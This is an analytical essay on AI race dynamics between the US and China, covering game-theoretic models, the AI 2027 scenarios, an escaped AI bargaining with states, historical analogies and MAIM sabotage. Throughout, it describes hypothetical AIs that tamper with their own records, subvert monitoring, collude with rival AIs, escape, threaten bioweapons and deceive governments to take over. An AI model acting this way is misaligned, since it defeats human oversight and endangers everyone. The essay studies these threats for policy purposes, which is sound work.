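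Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modeled a simple version of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

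Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut is still worth making, and the other team reasons the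 same way. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are both 0.005.

The race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. An agreement to choose complete safety would double each team's expected payoff to 0.5, but each would be tempted to break it. A team facing a completely safe rival could raise its own expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.82.

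The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity makes the race much safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the effect of adding teams. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams lower the danger because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

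More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If all capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leading team's safety level can be only as high as its lead. Two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1 are one-third apart on average, so the winner's average safety level is one-third and the chance of disaster is two-thirds. OpenBrain's committee reasons similarly when it weighs a pause against DeepCent's two-month lag.

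The model best fits two states that are still deciding how much risk to take and that would each regard the other's victory as a catastrophe. It fits less well once one of them has a suspect AI, because the teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot sign a treaty, steal each other's work, or stop when they find worrying evidence. Each state is also a single team in the model, whereas the United States has several competing companies. Merging them would reduce the number of teams, but in *AI 2027* it also frightens China, an effect the model cannot capture because its level of enmity is fixed.

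The model's result about information covers what teams know about each other's capabilities, but not what they know about the danger. A government that warned its rival about an escaped AI would reveal something about both its capabilities and the danger, so the model can't show whether warnings make a race safer.

### Would leaders fear their own AI more than the rival?

The committee's vote to continue may seem too reckless to be believable. A government with good evidence that its AI is misaligned has little reason to use it to win the race, since the AI would be the real winner. In the race ending, China's leader is already frightened enough in November 2027 to offer concessions. Kokotajlo himself pointed out in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a country's AI is far more likely to turn on its owners than its nuclear weapons are to go off by accident.

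*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes three American companies within a month of each other. The government orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment, but the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The president has Agent-4 shut down because it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", even though this could give China the lead. The government begins to consider a joint pause.

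Beijing interprets the same test results differently. By then, Agent-4 has secretly helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with Deep-1, China's leading model. Chinese experts rely on Deep-1 to help them understand the American tests, and they come to suspect that the United States rejected Agent-4 for refusing to serve American dominance. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution but keeps using its own model, which Agent-4 has already made far more capable.

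The smaller a government's lead, the stronger the evidence it needs to justify a pause. Suppose a government counts an AI takeover as a loss of 100 and a Chinese victory as a loss of 50. If it continues, it will certainly stay ahead of China. If it pauses, it avoids any risk from its own AI, but China has a 40% chance of overtaking it, which is an expected loss of 20. It should pause only if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 20%. With a larger lead, China might have only a 10% chance of overtaking it, and the threshold would fall to 5%.

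The threshold also depends on whether the rival's AI is safer. If China's AI is just as likely to take over, a pause removes less of the danger, and the threshold for the shorter lead rises from 20% to 25%. A joint pause would avoid this problem, because neither government would have to worry about what the other's AI might do in the meantime.

The objection is therefore sound when the evidence is strong and the lead is long. In *AI 2027*, the evidence is circumstantial and the lead is two months, so people who want to continue can believe they are being careful. The story would be much less plausible if OpenBrain had already caught Agent-4's copies contradicting each other, as it does in the slowdown ending after restricting them. The company had to slow down somewhat before it could get evidence that good.

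In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a later work by the AI Futures Project, one participant asked what would happen if each government could run a superintelligent AI without the other noticing. Each would then have to fear misalignment enough to hold back even if it thought the other might go ahead. This takes much more conviction than joining a pause that both sides can check.

### Would the two countries' AIs work together?

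All three endings rely on AIs from rival countries striking a deal, which they may not do. AIs with different aims have reasons to distrust each other, and one of them could gain by reporting the other to its makers. Existing AI systems have no known way to merge or bind themselves to a bargain. If they develop such abilities gradually, people may see early, clumsy attempts at collusion and have time to react. One of the AIs might also be aligned and could warn people about the other.

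The 2026 scenario addresses some of this. Its author, named only as Steven, accepts that each misaligned AI would prefer to cooperate while it was useful and then seize power alone. They stay together because neither is strong enough to do without the other. They make a deal with Elara-3, an aligned AI, only after building up weapons and pushing countries towards war. The deal gives Deep-2 (the new name for Deep-1) half of the resources in space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. To enforce it until a trustworthy successor is ready, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

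The AIs thus face their own commitment problem, which they solve by building Consensus-1, a new AI that both sides trust to keep the bargain. Steven tried endings without Consensus-1, or with a fairer version of it, and ran into problems with each. He was unsure whether this reflected a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happened in the group's exercises. He also conceded that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and would probably have found some way to resist.

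The number of AI developers affects the chance that every AI is misaligned. If two AIs each had a 50% chance of being misaligned, and the chances were independent, there would be a 25% chance that both were. But developers who use similar training methods may make similar mistakes. In both scenarios the Chinese programme also builds on a stolen American model, so a flaw could pass from one country to the other. Greater variety among AIs would make it more likely that at least one was aligned, as Elara-3 is, but also that at least one was not.

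Safer-4 is aligned and correctly suspects DeepCent-2, but its suspicion helps only if people believe it, and Beijing has no reason to trust an American AI's opinion of a Chinese one. Collusion between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 is also less important to the race ending than it first appears. *AI 2027* places humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the two AIs make their pact. If DeepCent-2 had refused to cooperate, Agent-5 would still have been running OpenBrain's research and advising the American government. OpenBrain would have been relying on DeepCent-2, which was also misaligned, to expose Agent-5.

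### What the same group thinks should happen

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends what the two governments should do before such a crisis. In the plan, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan's central demand is a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to the plan, sets out what each country would have to accept. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and tell each other where their existing ones are. They would move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as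 able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. The plan estimates that the two governments would find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

AI companies would also have to publish how they train their models. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo added that new data centres should be destroyed if the agreement broke down, so that neither side could restart the race with far more computing power than before. If an AI escaped anyway, Alexander writes, people should be ready to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy. That could weaken a joint response, because two states that were both prepared to trade with an AI would find it harder to promise each other to refuse its offers.

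Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares many American worries about AI and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Plan A assumes that America makes wise decisions and that other countries cheat whenever cheating would benefit them. Its authors still do not expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, and report that Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it is adopted. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites estimates of 3–15% from individual authors, and a chance of about 48% that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

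Friedman objects that a plan meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. The authors partly concede this by calling Plan A a recommendation and giving it low odds. The objection is still central, since in *AI 2027* the two countries already have much of the technology to verify a slowdown but fail to agree because neither trusts the other. Better inspection would help only if it were good enough to overcome that distrust.

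Another problem, raised by a reader of the AI Futures Project blog, is that China could sign the agreement, keep a secret project going and benefit even if the project failed, because the agreement would have slowed America down. The authors put the chance that such a project would win at under 10% and conclude that it would not be worth starting. Their estimate addresses the fear that China would win by cheating, but China might still cheat because it would have little to lose by trying. Heavy penalties for hidden chips might deter it, although a government that discovered some would have to choose between punishing its rival and preserving the agreement.

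Kokotajlo now favours a first step that needs less trust. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argued that slowing down in America would slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American work.

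## What happens if the AI offers one state help against the other

Even a US–China agreement with thorough inspections could fail if an escaped AI made one of the two countries a better offer. The AI in RAND's exercise never communicated, and the AIs in *AI 2027* make their most important deals with each other. But in his 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman described an AI that bargains directly with governments.

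### What the AI could sell, and who might buy

Shulman argues that if distrust drives the great powers to race on AI without taking proper care, countries that have fallen behind may also give up a lot for access to the most advanced systems. In his example, the United States and its allies are in the lead. An escaped AI approaches outcast states such as North Korea, or other great powers such as China and Russia, and asks for workers and facilities to build robots or server farms that it will control. In return, it gives its partner the technology to catch up.

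The AI would have a lot to offer either state, since it embodies research that Shulman thinks might be worth as much as the planet. It could also hand over some technology immediately, so the recipient could check that it worked before providing much in return.

The countries that would gain most from the AI's help may not be the most useful to it. North Korea is far behind and has few allies, but it also has few chips and little spare electricity. China would be a far more useful partner because it has so many factories, power stations and data centres. But it is only months behind the United States, so it has less catching up to do and more to lose if the AI turns on it. If the AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory that had taken the lead, the United States would instead be tempted to accept its help to catch up.

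A government might accept the AI's offer mainly because it feared that another would. In Shulman's account, a country that refuses has to consider that the leading powers will keep advancing, or that another government or organisation will take the deal. This could sway even a government that thinks the deal is bad for everyone, because its refusal would not stop others from accepting. A promise between Washington and Beijing to refuse would not remove this fear, because the AI could approach other countries. If it approached five countries, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be only 59%.

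The AI could also make threats. Biological weapons need much less heavy equipment than nuclear ones, and Shulman argues that an AI able to kill most people with them could deter attacks as the nuclear superpowers do. Governments might then hesitate to destroy its data centres. The AI could also release a disease that killed slowly and give the cure only to those who surrendered, or threaten the lives of individual leaders. Once it had a partner country, it could help find the hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missiles of that country's enemies, which would make the partnership dangerous to attack. Shulman concludes that an AI able to strengthen its allies this much would need fewer of them.

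Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be stupid enough to accept such a "faustian bargain". He argued that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing all its power, since the AI was bargaining only to take over. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise the AI might keep. He said the AI could argue that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, and that it could treat its partners well while giving up little. Shulman did not think the AI could talk anyone into anything, but expected it to combine persuasion with threats and rewards.

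Patel's objection is strongest if the AI asks for a robot army at the outset, and weaker if it first asks for one data centre in exchange for a useful drug or a better chip design, then asks for more later. Shulman does not estimate how likely any government would be to accept, so the argument shows only that such a deal is possible.

### The stag hunt with an offer

In the earlier stag hunt, the payoffs were 10 for a joint response, 0 for joining alone and 6 for self-defence, so each state needed to be at least 60% confident that the other would join. Now suppose the AI offers one state a deal worth 16 if the AI keeps its promise and 0 if it does not. Assume for now that the rival has no such offer and that the deal is worth the same whatever the rival does.

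| Chance that the AI keeps its promise | Value of accepting | Confidence in the rival needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8 | 60% |
| 40% | 6.4 | 64% |
| 50% | 8 | 80% |
| 60% | 9.6 | 96% |
| 70% | 11.2 | No level is high enough |

If the state sees a 30% chance that the AI will keep its word, the offer is worth less than the 6 the state can get by defending itself, so it changes nothing. At 50%, the offer is worth 8, and the state needs to be 80% confident in its rival before it refuses. A government that is 70% confident would have joined the response without the offer, but now it accepts the deal.

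If the AI is more than 62.5% likely to keep its promise, accepting is worth more than the 10 from a joint response and is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the AI makes the same offer to both states, the stag hunt can become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it has promised each state an advantage over the other, so it can keep only one of the promises. If there is a 70% chance that it keeps one, each state has a 35% chance of getting the 16, which is worth 5.6. Both would have done better with a joint response, but neither gains by refusing alone if its own defence is worth only 2 against a rival with the AI's help.

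A government may accept an offer even if it thinks the AI will probably break its promise, because it fears that its rival will accept first. Suppose the AI will deal only with the first government to accept, and one government has already given up on a joint response. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will keep its promise, so the offer is worth 4.8. If it is sure that its rival will refuse, its own defence is worth 6, so it refuses too. If it thinks there is an even chance that its rival will accept, its own defence is worth only 4 on average, so it accepts. It would accept whenever it put the chance of its rival accepting above 30%.

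The two governments could reduce this fear by telling each other about every approach the AI made. Reporting an offer would be some evidence that a government did not mean to accept it, although the government might report one offer and hide another. The leading country could also share some of the technology the AI was offering. If this reduced the value of the deal from 16 to 12, an offer with a 50% chance of being kept would be worth 6, no more than going it alone. But the leading country would have to give up part of its lead before it knew whether the AI would offer anything.

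### Could anyone believe the AI's promise?

So far the chance that the AI keeps its promise has been a number chosen for convenience. Goldstein's paper on war between AI systems and humanity offers a way to think about what it might be. It uses a standard theory in which war is a failure to bargain. If two sides with equal chances of winning fight over something worth 100, and the fighting destroys 20, each can expect 40. Both would be better off with any split that gave each more than 40. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep to the split.

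Trust is hardest when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose a state now has an 80% chance of defeating the AI, so fighting would be worth 64 to it. The AI offers it 70 in exchange for new data centres and keeps 30 for itself. Once the data centres are running, the AI has the 80% chance of winning. It can expect 64 from a fight, so it has no reason to settle for 30. The state could keep the peace only by giving the AI at least 64, which would leave the state with 36 or less. A state that foresees this does better to fight at the start.

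Goldstein gives three reasons to expect an AI's power to grow after a deal. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve themselves. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than gradual shifts in power, which sometimes allow the two sides to adjust their bargain.

Some bargains are unstable because the thing being bargained over would shift the balance of power between the two sides. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage. He applies the same reasoning to disputes over whether an AI may improve itself or must accept an off switch. It applies at least as well to Shulman's deal, since the servers and robots the state gives the AI would later allow the AI to ignore the state.

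The AI could avoid part of this problem by handing over technology in advance, such as a working chip design or a vaccine, which would remain useful even if the AI changed its mind. The state would then have the technology, but it still couldn't be sure what the AI would do to the state afterwards. The state also has a commitment problem, since it could take the technology and then cut off the AI's electricity. An AI that expected this would insist on controlling the machines it runs on, and that demand should worry the state most.

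Agreements between human enemies often rest on boundaries both sides can recognise, such as a coastline. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, so humans and an AI may find it hard to agree on such boundaries. A state that allowed an AI to run in one province could not easily tell whether it had also spread to another.

All this suggests that a careful government would put the chance of the AI keeping its promise quite low, perhaps low enough for the offer to change nothing. But Goldstein expects governments to misjudge AI systems, because their capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and many people assume that AIs will always be obedient. A government that felt sure it could switch the AI off later would not worry much about whether the AI would keep its promises.

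A government would also have to compare the AI's promise with its rival's. If Beijing felt certain that the United States would use a decisive lead to overthrow it, it might prefer to deal with an AI that would probably cheat. Goldstein recommends ways to make peace between humans and AIs more stable, such as limiting how fast AI systems improve and giving them a place in democratic institutions. If such measures made an AI's promises more believable, they might prevent a war between AIs and all of humanity but also make a separate deal with one country more tempting. In the game, if the chance that the AI keeps its word rises from 30% to 50%, the confidence that each state needs in the other rises from 60% to 80%.

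Goldstein's reasoning applies best to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, because a much weaker AI would have little to offer a state and a much stronger one would not need a partner.

### Would a government know it was dealing with a rogue AI?

A government can refuse a rogue AI's offers only if it recognises them. Patel suggested that an AI might pose as a criminal gang that needed a server farm because no cloud company would rent to it. Shulman thought an AI could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea's government does, and hire people who did not know whom they were working for. An AI might also pose as a researcher with secrets to sell from a rival laboratory. Intelligence services want to hear from such people, so a government could not simply ignore every anonymous offer of advanced technology.

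The AI might not need a disguise if it already worked for the government. In Shulman's scenario, AI systems have subverted their own monitoring, and countries trying to stay ahead of each other keep building data centres and automated weapons for them. Each government thinks it is using its own AI against a foreign rival. It gives that AI the kind of help an escaped one would have to bargain for, without ever deciding to side with an AI.

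Two governments could therefore promise in good faith to refuse a rogue AI and still end up helping it. They would be more likely to avoid this if the promise also covered the resources an AI needs. For example, both countries could require data centres to check who was renting large amounts of computing power and why. Such checks might catch a fake gang or a front company, but not an AI that the government itself had put in charge of the computers.

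Officials who suspected the truth might also prefer not to look into it. A ministry that had received a remarkable new weapon from an unknown supplier would have a motive to believe the supplier's story, especially if it thought the other country was being offered the same thing.

### Tlaxcala and Cortés

Shulman supported his argument with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small force with better weapons defeated an empire by finding local allies. The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces east of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala is the closest precedent for a state that accepts a dangerous newcomer's help against a rival it already knows.

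Tlaxcala had good reason to want help against the Aztecs. In a letter reproduced in Fitch (2004), the Spanish commander Hernán Cortés told his king what the Tlaxcalans said when they made peace with him. They said they had never had a master, but that the Aztecs had surrounded them and cut off their salt and cotton. Cortés wanted to impress the king, so the letter is not neutral, but the Tlaxcalans' hostility to the Aztecs is well established.

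The Tlaxcalans did not welcome the Spaniards at first. In September 1519 they ambushed Cortés and fought him for about two weeks. Historians disagree about who was winning. Gibson, in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, wrote that Tlaxcala joined the Spaniards only after the Spaniards had defeated it. Hassig, in *Xicotencatl*, argues that Cortés was close to defeat, with about 250 Spaniards left, not all of them fit, and every surviving horse wounded. He argues that the Tlaxcalans changed sides because their own losses were heavy and because they had seen how well Spanish weapons broke up enemy formations. Even a few Spaniards fighting alongside the large Tlaxcalan army could be very valuable against the Aztecs.

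Tlaxcala may also have tested its new ally. In October 1519 the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a nearby city that had recently gone over to the Aztecs. The Spaniards said they had discovered a plot, but Hassig finds no good evidence for one and suspects that the Tlaxcalans prompted the attack. The massacre removed an enemy on Tlaxcala's border and committed Cortés to its side. An AI could similarly damage a government's rival, and the government might take this for loyalty.

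Tlaxcala had another chance to choose sides in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. According to *La alianza hispano tlaxcalteca* (Vázquez Morales, 2020), the new Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac, sent envoys to Tlaxcala. He proposed that they forget past wrongs and unite all the peoples of the region against the invaders, and he offered salt, cloth and gold. One Tlaxcalan leader, Maxixcatzin, argued that the Aztecs would break their promises as soon as the Spaniards were gone. The general Xicotencatl the Younger wanted to accept, but Maxixcatzin prevailed and the envoys went home without an alliance.

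This closely resembles the stag hunt with an offer. Tlaxcala's rival proposed a joint response, and Tlaxcala refused because it trusted the rival less than the Spanish newcomers. The details are less certain than the outcome. Hassig warns that most accounts of Xicotencatl's opposition date from decades later, when the Spaniards wanted to justify having hanged him.

Vázquez Morales reports that Cortés offered Tlaxcala a share of everything they conquered, in particular Cholula, Huexotzinco and Tepeyacac. According to Hassig, the Tlaxcalans themselves demanded lordship over these three cities as a condition of continuing the alliance. In 1521 tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans helped Cortés besiege and capture Tenochtitlan.

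The Tlaxcalans' rewards were mixed. Wood notes in the encyclopedia entry *Tlaxcala* that the Spaniards did not build a city over theirs or divide their labour and tribute among individual Spaniards, though they usually did both elsewhere. Around 1550, Tlaxcala still had a strong Indigenous government. But Gibson found that many of its privileges were only honorary. The Spanish crown exempted it from tribute, but it paid every year from 1521. It also had to send workers outside the province despite being exempt. By the end of the century, disease had killed much of its population, Spanish cattle were damaging its fields, and officials were going to prison because they could not pay the royal tribute.

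The Tlaxcalans had understood their immediate situation well, but they may have misjudged the kind of power they were dealing with. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) explains that Mexican empires generally taxed the cities they defeated and left them to run their own affairs, while Spain was beginning to rule its conquests directly. The Tlaxcalans expected something like the old arrangement. A government dealing with an AI might similarly assume that the AI wanted what foreign powers usually want, such as influence or money, and would stop once it had enough.

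Before working on *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo used Cortés's conquest of Mexico to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming superiority to take over. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he noted that Cortés landed with about 500 men, and put the final army at about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. He imagined a future conflict between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers gradually became the real rulers. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

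Kokotajlo, who said he was not a historian and invited corrections, described Tlaxcala in 1520 as a city thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. But it had never been part of their empire, and it had already been Cortés's ally for most of a year. After readers stressed the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit when he had read more. Smallpox did affect the politics of the alliance, since it killed both Cuitláhuac and Maxixcatzin in 1520. These corrections don't undermine Kokotajlo's point about allies, but they make it harder to say how much Cortés owed to his own skill.

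Hassig argues that the Tlaxcalans, whom later writers called traitors to their people, had no common "Indian" interest to betray. Tlaxcala, the Aztecs and other peoples each had their own interests, as did factions within them. Maxixcatzin and Xicotencatl were rivals for power, and each may have opposed the other's policy towards the Spaniards partly for that reason. American and Chinese leaders, by contrast, have heard warnings that AI could threaten humanity as a whole, but a faction in either country might still accept an AI's help to win a struggle at home.

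The comparison with Tlaxcala may make a deal with an AI look better than it would be. Patel observed that conquerors usually have a reason to spare the people they conquer, because much of a territory's value lies in its population. Spain wanted workers and taxpayers, and it needed Tlaxcalan soldiers for later wars. An AI with enough robots might need no one, and would then have little reason to give its former partner even the partial privileges that Tlaxcala received. Tlaxcala was also less able than a nuclear power to stop the newcomer. If it had helped to destroy Cortés, more Spaniards would probably have come, so refusing to side with him may not have left it better off in the long run. The United States and China might be able to stop an AI together, which would make siding with it a much worse choice than it was for Tlaxcala.

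### Germany and Lenin

Germany made a similar choice in 1917, with a much better idea of whom it was helping. It was fighting Russia in the east and Britain and France in the west, and the United States had just entered the war against it. A revolution had overthrown the Russian tsar in March, but the new government kept fighting. Vladimir Lenin, the exiled leader of the Bolsheviks, wanted Russia to leave the war. In April Germany let Lenin and about thirty companions cross its territory by train on their way home from Switzerland. It also sent the Bolsheviks money, although historians still argue about how much and what difference it made.

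The gamble seemed to succeed within a year. The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and soon agreed to an armistice. In March 1918 they signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, under which Russia gave up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic lands. These territories held about a third of the old empire's population and most of its coal mines. Germany moved dozens of divisions west for an offensive that it hoped would win the war before the Americans arrived in force.

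The gain lasted eight months. The offensive failed, and the armistice of November 1918 made Germany give up the treaty. Germany had also kept about a million men in the east to hold and exploit what it had won.

By then the Bolsheviks were working against the German government. The treaty forbade each side to spread propaganda against the other, but the Soviet embassy in Berlin gave money to German revolutionaries anyway. Germany expelled the embassy's staff in early November 1918, a few days before a revolution ended the monarchy. Military defeat, hunger and a naval mutiny did far more than Russian money to cause that revolution. Moscow kept supporting attempts at a communist uprising in Germany until 1923. Erich Ludendorff, who had largely directed Germany's war effort, wrote in his memoirs that Lenin's journey had been justified on military grounds, but that the government should have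 made sure Germany did not fall too.

Lenin's case shows a weakness in the game above, which assumes that the AI either keeps its whole promise or breaks all of it. Germany did not have to trust Lenin to take Russia out of the war, because he wanted to do that for his own reasons, but it had much less reason to expect him to leave Germany alone afterwards. Similarly, if an AI wanted to weaken the United States, China could count on its help with that without believing anything it said about the future. A government under pressure might give most weight to the part of the offer it could rely on.

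The two cases differ most in how much power the helper had over the one it helped. Lenin arrived in Russia with a small party and had to win over or defeat everyone else there. When the Bolsheviks delayed signing the treaty, the German army advanced until they accepted harsher terms. A state that gave an AI data centres and factories might have no such way to enforce its bargain a year later. Copies of the AI could also be running in many countries, including the one that helped it.

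Germany's enemies also came to want the Bolsheviks contained. The armistice of November 1918 let the Allies decide when German troops should leave the former Russian territories, and the Allies kept some in the Baltic for a time to hold back the Red Army. By then Germany had lost the war, and the Bolsheviks had been in power for a year.

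## A proposal to make rivalry a safeguard

Fear of a rival can make a government more alert to the rival's mistakes. A company whose AI is behaving oddly has commercial reasons to think the problem is small, and its government may not want to give up a lead. A foreign intelligence service has neither motive, so if it is already watching the company, it might notice that an AI is slipping out of control before the company admits it.

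Beijing seems to be paying attention to the risks of advanced AI. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. The country's internet regulator also warned about advanced models escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. These warnings show that officials have thought about the danger, but they are also a way to criticise a rival. They don't reveal how much Chinese intelligence can see inside an American laboratory.

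Suppose, for illustration, that an American laboratory would notice 60 out of 100 potential escapes in time, and Chinese intelligence would notice 12 of the 40 the laboratory missed. If Beijing warned Washington about half of those 12, and Washington acted on half of those warnings, the spying would prevent only three escapes.

### How the threat would work

The main plan for using this fear is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence. Each would prepare to disable the other's project and would hold back on its own because it expected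 the same treatment.

Both countries could make the threat, but the one that is behind, currently China, has more reason to. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that Russia may have even more reason, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

The threatened actions escalate from espionage to covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres and their power supply. Beyond that, a state could attack targets unrelated to AI. It would escalate gradually to give the other side chances to back down.

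Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name as a clear reason to act an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it.

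Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss their thresholds, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. Delaney lists further steps for supporters of MAIM, such as building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and keeping cybersecurity below the strictest level so that rivals can monitor the work.

Weaker security could be a mistake if the danger is a rogue AI. A laboratory that foreign spies can enter may also be easier for an AI to escape from, and the spies might steal the AI, as they do with Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. In reply to one critique, a defender of MAIM even counted model theft as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

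### Two different reasons to attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence project can threaten a state's survival in two ways. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI, which would then be a threat itself. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the rival's allies would have good reason to fear a loss of control.

These two fears call for different remedies. If China fears American domination, a safer American AI would not reassure it, because that AI would serve Washington more reliably. Better containment would satisfy China if it fears a loss of control over AI, and Washington would want that too. China might need a threat to make the United States give up an advantage, but evidence might be enough to persuade Washington to deal with an AI that also endangered Americans.

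James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI could not make a state highly confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The rival could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its systems off outside networks. This gives China a reason to worry less about domination, but not about a loss of control, because nuclear weapons would not deter an escaped AI that had no country to defend.

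Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on MAIM to deal with a recursion that is getting out of control. For AI agents that have already escaped control, they rely instead on nonproliferation, the part of their strategy that tries to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips out of the wrong hands.

### A warning, a demand or an attack

Suppose Chinese spies are reading messages between employees of an American AI company. The company's safety researchers report that a model has been altering records of its own activity, and Chinese network monitors see data flowing from the company to rented servers in Asia. The company's managers think the cause is a software fault. Beijing could warn Washington privately, demand that the project stop, or sabotage it.

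A private warning would reveal that China had been spying, and China would probably lose that access. Washington might suspect a trick to slow down a leading American project, but it could investigate because the company is in the United States. China's network records would be especially useful, since the AI would have had less chance to tamper with them than DeepCent-2 has to tamper with its tests in *AI 2027*.

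A demand to stop would add a threat, and Delaney thinks American leaders might see giving in to it as weak even when it was in their interest, although they could present a pause as their own safety decision. That would be easier if the demand stayed secret. China could also make its motives more believable by pausing its own most advanced project. If it kept training new models, Washington would reasonably conclude that it wanted to catch up.

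Sabotage would not need Washington's agreement, but it could make the accident harder to understand. It might damage files and delete records just as staff were trying to work out whether their AI was doing so. Staff might then blame Chinese hackers for everything and rely on the AI to repel them. If investigators traced the sabotage to China, Washington could treat it as an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

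The AI might react as well. Rendall and colleagues describe a standoff in which people fear that an AI will overpower them and the AI expects them to shut it down, so both have a reason to attack first. If an attack on its data centre failed, an AI that had been waiting for a better moment might decide to escape at once.

To compare a warning with sabotage, suppose, again with invented numbers, that China would lose 100 if the AI escaped. A warning has a 50% chance of preventing the escape and gives up intelligence worth 1. Sabotage has a 70% chance of preventing it, but a 10% risk of causing a war in which China would lose another 100. China's expected losses are then as follows.

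| Chance of escape if China does nothing | Do nothing | Warn | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 11 | 16 |
| 60% | 60 | 31 | 28 |

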